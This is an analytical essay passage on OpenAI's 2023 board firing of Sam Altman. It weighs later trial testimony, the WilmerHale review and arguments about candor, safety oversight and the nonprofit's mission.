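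*Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, by Marcus, quotes a more serious allegation that Toner made in 2024. She said Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which made it "basically impossible to know how well those safety processes were working". She also said that after she published a research paper, he lied to other directors to get her off the board. Sutskever said in an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit that he too had disliked the paper, which he remembered as praising the rival company Anthropic, and that at one point he had supported asking her to leave. So Altman was not alone in wanting her gone, although this doesn't settle whether he lied to other directors.

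McCauley described "buckets of concerns", including lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from OpenAI's senior leaders. The Mendocino Voice (2026) quotes her testimony that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

At the request of the three outside directors, Sutskever compiled a 52-page memo making the case against Altman. It opened with the charge that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying" and set his executives against one another. Sutskever sent it only to those directors. He testified that if Altman had learned of their discussions, Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever thought the right response was to dismiss Altman, and had been considering it for at least a year.

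The memo relied heavily on Murati. Sutskever said that most or all of its screenshots came from her, and that he had not checked her accounts with the other people involved. One section alleged that Altman had misrepresented a colleague's opinion about OpenAI's internal safety board, which reviewed new models before release, but Sutskever never asked the colleague about it. Murati has since testified about what seems to be the same episode. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board, and she answered "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth, according to *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

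Altman disputed testimony that he was dishonest, telling the jury he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". The court dismissed Musk's claims because they were filed too late, so it never had to decide whom to believe. Still, several people who worked closely with Altman gave similar accounts under oath, which makes it hard to argue that the directors invented their distrust.

### Candor and safety

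The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to review the firing. The firm interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024 but not the report itself. WilmerHale found that a "breakdown in trust" had led to the firing and that the directors' announcement had described their reasons accurately. It also found that the directors had not acted out of worry about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, the speed of its work or its finances. It concluded that they had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

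These last two findings are compatible, because a board with discretion may dismiss a chief executive it could also have kept. "Did not mandate removal" therefore does not mean that removal was unjustified. The new board, not WilmerHale, declared full confidence in Altman. The summary gives no examples of the conduct that destroyed the directors' trust, so readers can't judge how close it came to requiring his removal. According to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024), Taylor told reporters that the review had also concluded that the old board "acted in good faith".

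The finding about product safety seems to count against the view that the directors were protecting humanity. Marcus answers that safety and candor are connected, because directors who couldn't trust Altman couldn't do their job of keeping OpenAI to its mission. Three of the four who voted to fire him did not work at the company, and they depended on its executives to tell them which models it planned to release and how it had tested them. A board that gets false answers can't tell a safe release from a dangerous one. It may also wait in vain for proof that a product is dangerous, because the chief executive controls much of what it hears. On this argument, the mission could give directors a reason to remove him before they knew of any unsafe product. Sutskever made a similar connection at the trial. He called Altman's behavior "not conducive to any grand goal" and counted building safe AGI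 among such goals, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, supported this view as an expert witness. Musk's side paid him $1,500 an hour, and he estimated that he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000. Schizer testified that a nonprofit's board may properly fire a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. Musk's lawyer then asked him to assume that Altman had released the model GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. OpenAI's lawyer objected that Schizer knew nothing about AI technology, and Schizer replied that he didn't need to know about it to assess a board's responsibilities.

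He was probably right about that, but his opinion is only as reliable as the facts he assumed. Sutskever, whose memo dealt with GPT-4 Turbo, said in his deposition that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the safety board.

The argument from candor also shows only that the directors needed reliable information, not that they had to dismiss Altman. They might have obtained that information by having safety staff report to them directly or by hiring an investigator. The argument isn't specific to charities, since a bank's directors would also want to remove a chief executive who lied to them. The duty to humanity made a difference to how much harm a misled board might allow and how little weight the directors had to give to investors' losses.

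### "Consistent with the mission"

Altman's supporters also appealed to the mission. Sutskever recalled a meeting after the firing at which executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that OpenAI's destruction would be consistent with the mission, and Sutskever thought she had put it "even more directly than that".

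In their letter to the board, the employees quoted the remark without naming Toner, accusing the directors of telling executives that OpenAI's destruction "would be consistent with the mission", according to Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that 747 of 770 employees had signed by the end of Monday 20 November. They agreed with the executives that the directors' resignation would "best serve our mission, company, stakeholders, employees and the public", as quoted in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. They wanted different directors, and suggested Taylor as one of them, but did not ask for an end to the nonprofit's control.

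The case for their position is strong. A charity that exists to make AGI go well needs people who know how to build it. If the same researchers had continued their work at Microsoft, still led by Altman, the public would have faced much the same technology without a charity in control of it.

Murati's position strengthens this case, because she wanted Altman to remain chief executive even though she had supplied much of the evidence against him and testified that he was "creating chaos". Her reason was that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Sutskever likewise testified that he signed the employees' letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed. His stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion by May 2026, though he said in his deposition that he had not been worried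 about losing his equity at the time.

Toner's reply was correct as a statement about the mission, though it sounded shocking. An outcome is "consistent with" the mission if the mission does not rule it out. The Charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with a safer project in some circumstances, and counts the mission as fulfilled if OpenAI helps someone else achieve it. If the directors had discovered that closing the company was the only way to stop OpenAI from releasing something catastrophic, a duty to humanity would have required them to close it.

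Sutskever testified that he could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which OpenAI's destruction would be consistent with its mission, but that at that point the answer was "definitely" no. The evidence favors his view of the situation at the time. The directors never claimed that OpenAI was about to cause a catastrophe, and WilmerHale found that concerns about product safety had not motivated them. Toner had shown that OpenAI's collapse need not betray its mission, but she still needed a reason to think that this collapse would leave humanity better off, or at least no worse off, than Altman's return.

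### What would have followed a collapse

Whether the firing served a duty to humanity depends on where the staff would have gone if OpenAI had collapsed. If they had scattered among universities and rival companies, AI development might have slowed for a while, which people who thought it was moving too fast might have welcomed. Microsoft's job offer and its license to OpenAI's technology made a slowdown much less likely, so a collapse would mostly have moved the work out of the nonprofit's control.

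Over the weekend after the firing, the directors talked to Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would take over OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he was "very unhappy" about the idea, that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", and that Toner seemed the most supportive. He didn't know which side had approached the other. The talks ended quickly, after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

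A merger with a company that put more emphasis on safety would have fit the spirit of the Charter's promise to assist such a project. But it probably wouldn't have solved the immediate problem, because employees who were ready to follow Altman to Microsoft had no obvious reason to stay and work for a competitor's executives.

The employees may also have been bluffing. The Irish Times reported on 21 November that the board was prepared to test their willingness to quit. If most of them had stayed, the directors could have preserved the company without reversing their decision. They never tested this, because they agreed that night to Altman's return.

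Marcus thinks this settlement shows the directors' good faith. He quotes Toner's later remark that many people did not want the company to fall apart, "us included", and distinguishes what the board preferred from what it was prepared to do in the worst case. The settlement also suggests that, when they had to choose, the directors did not think the mission justified losing OpenAI in this case.

### A rushed decision

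The directors should have considered that choice before they voted. WilmerHale found that they had expected the firing to ease OpenAI's management problems and "did not anticipate" that it would destabilize the company. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way". Yet losing the staff would have harmed the mission itself.

WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever agreed that "the process was rushed", and put this down to the board's inexperience "in board matters". His memo had suggested people the directors might want to talk to, but he did not recall discussing this with them. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that secondhand knowledge could be useful but was "an invitation for further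 investigation".

The directors could argue for moving quickly because they had four of the six votes and would have lost their majority if one of them had changed sides. They believed Altman was skilled at turning people against each other, and if Toner was right, he had already tried to remove one of the four. Warning him or interviewing his colleagues would have been risky.

That explains the directors' secrecy before the vote much better than their silence after it. Once Altman was out, they needed employees to accept the decision, and Murati was pressing them for a fuller justification. They may have feared a lawsuit or exposing the people who had confided in them, but they gave staff very little reason to take their side. IAI's *We need to democratize AI* objected that OpenAI and "the rest of us" were at the mercy of four people who had explained themselves only in the vaguest terms.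 Withholding evidence is a particular problem for directors who claim to serve humanity, because the public can't judge that claim without it.

The directors have a better defense on the traditional duty of loyalty than on the duty of care. The three outsiders held no equity in OpenAI and do not appear to have made money from the decision. Toner arguably had a personal interest in removing a chief executive who wanted her off the board, but she needed three other votes to do it. On care, the directors' failure to conduct a proper inquiry is harder to defend, even though Murati's testimony later supported part of what they believed.

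### The argument in 2024

Toner and McCauley defended the firing in a May 2024 article for The Economist, *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*. They stood by it because of the board's duty to "provide independent oversight and protect the company's public-interest mission", as quoted in The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024). But they no longer had much faith in self-governance, the arrangement that had given them that duty. They wrote that it "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", and called on governments to regulate AI.

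Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine that they did not accept these claims. They wrote that WilmerHale's findings "rejected the idea" that any safety concern had required replacing Altman, and that in six months of almost daily contact they had found him "highly forthcoming". Marcus complained that they were attacking a straw man, since the old board had cited a lack of candor and had never claimed an immediate danger. He was right that their reply did not address the breakdown in trust that WilmerHale had confirmed. Their experience with Altman is relevant to whether he could work with a board, but it is weak evidence about how he had treated the previous one.

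After the failed attempt to remove Altman, three of the four directors who had voted against him left, and the new board began by expressing confidence in him. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee whom Musk's lawyers called as a witness, testified that she had worried the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience". But the new board also strengthened OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline. The hotline gave employees a way to report problems without going through Altman, which would have helped the old directors in 2023.
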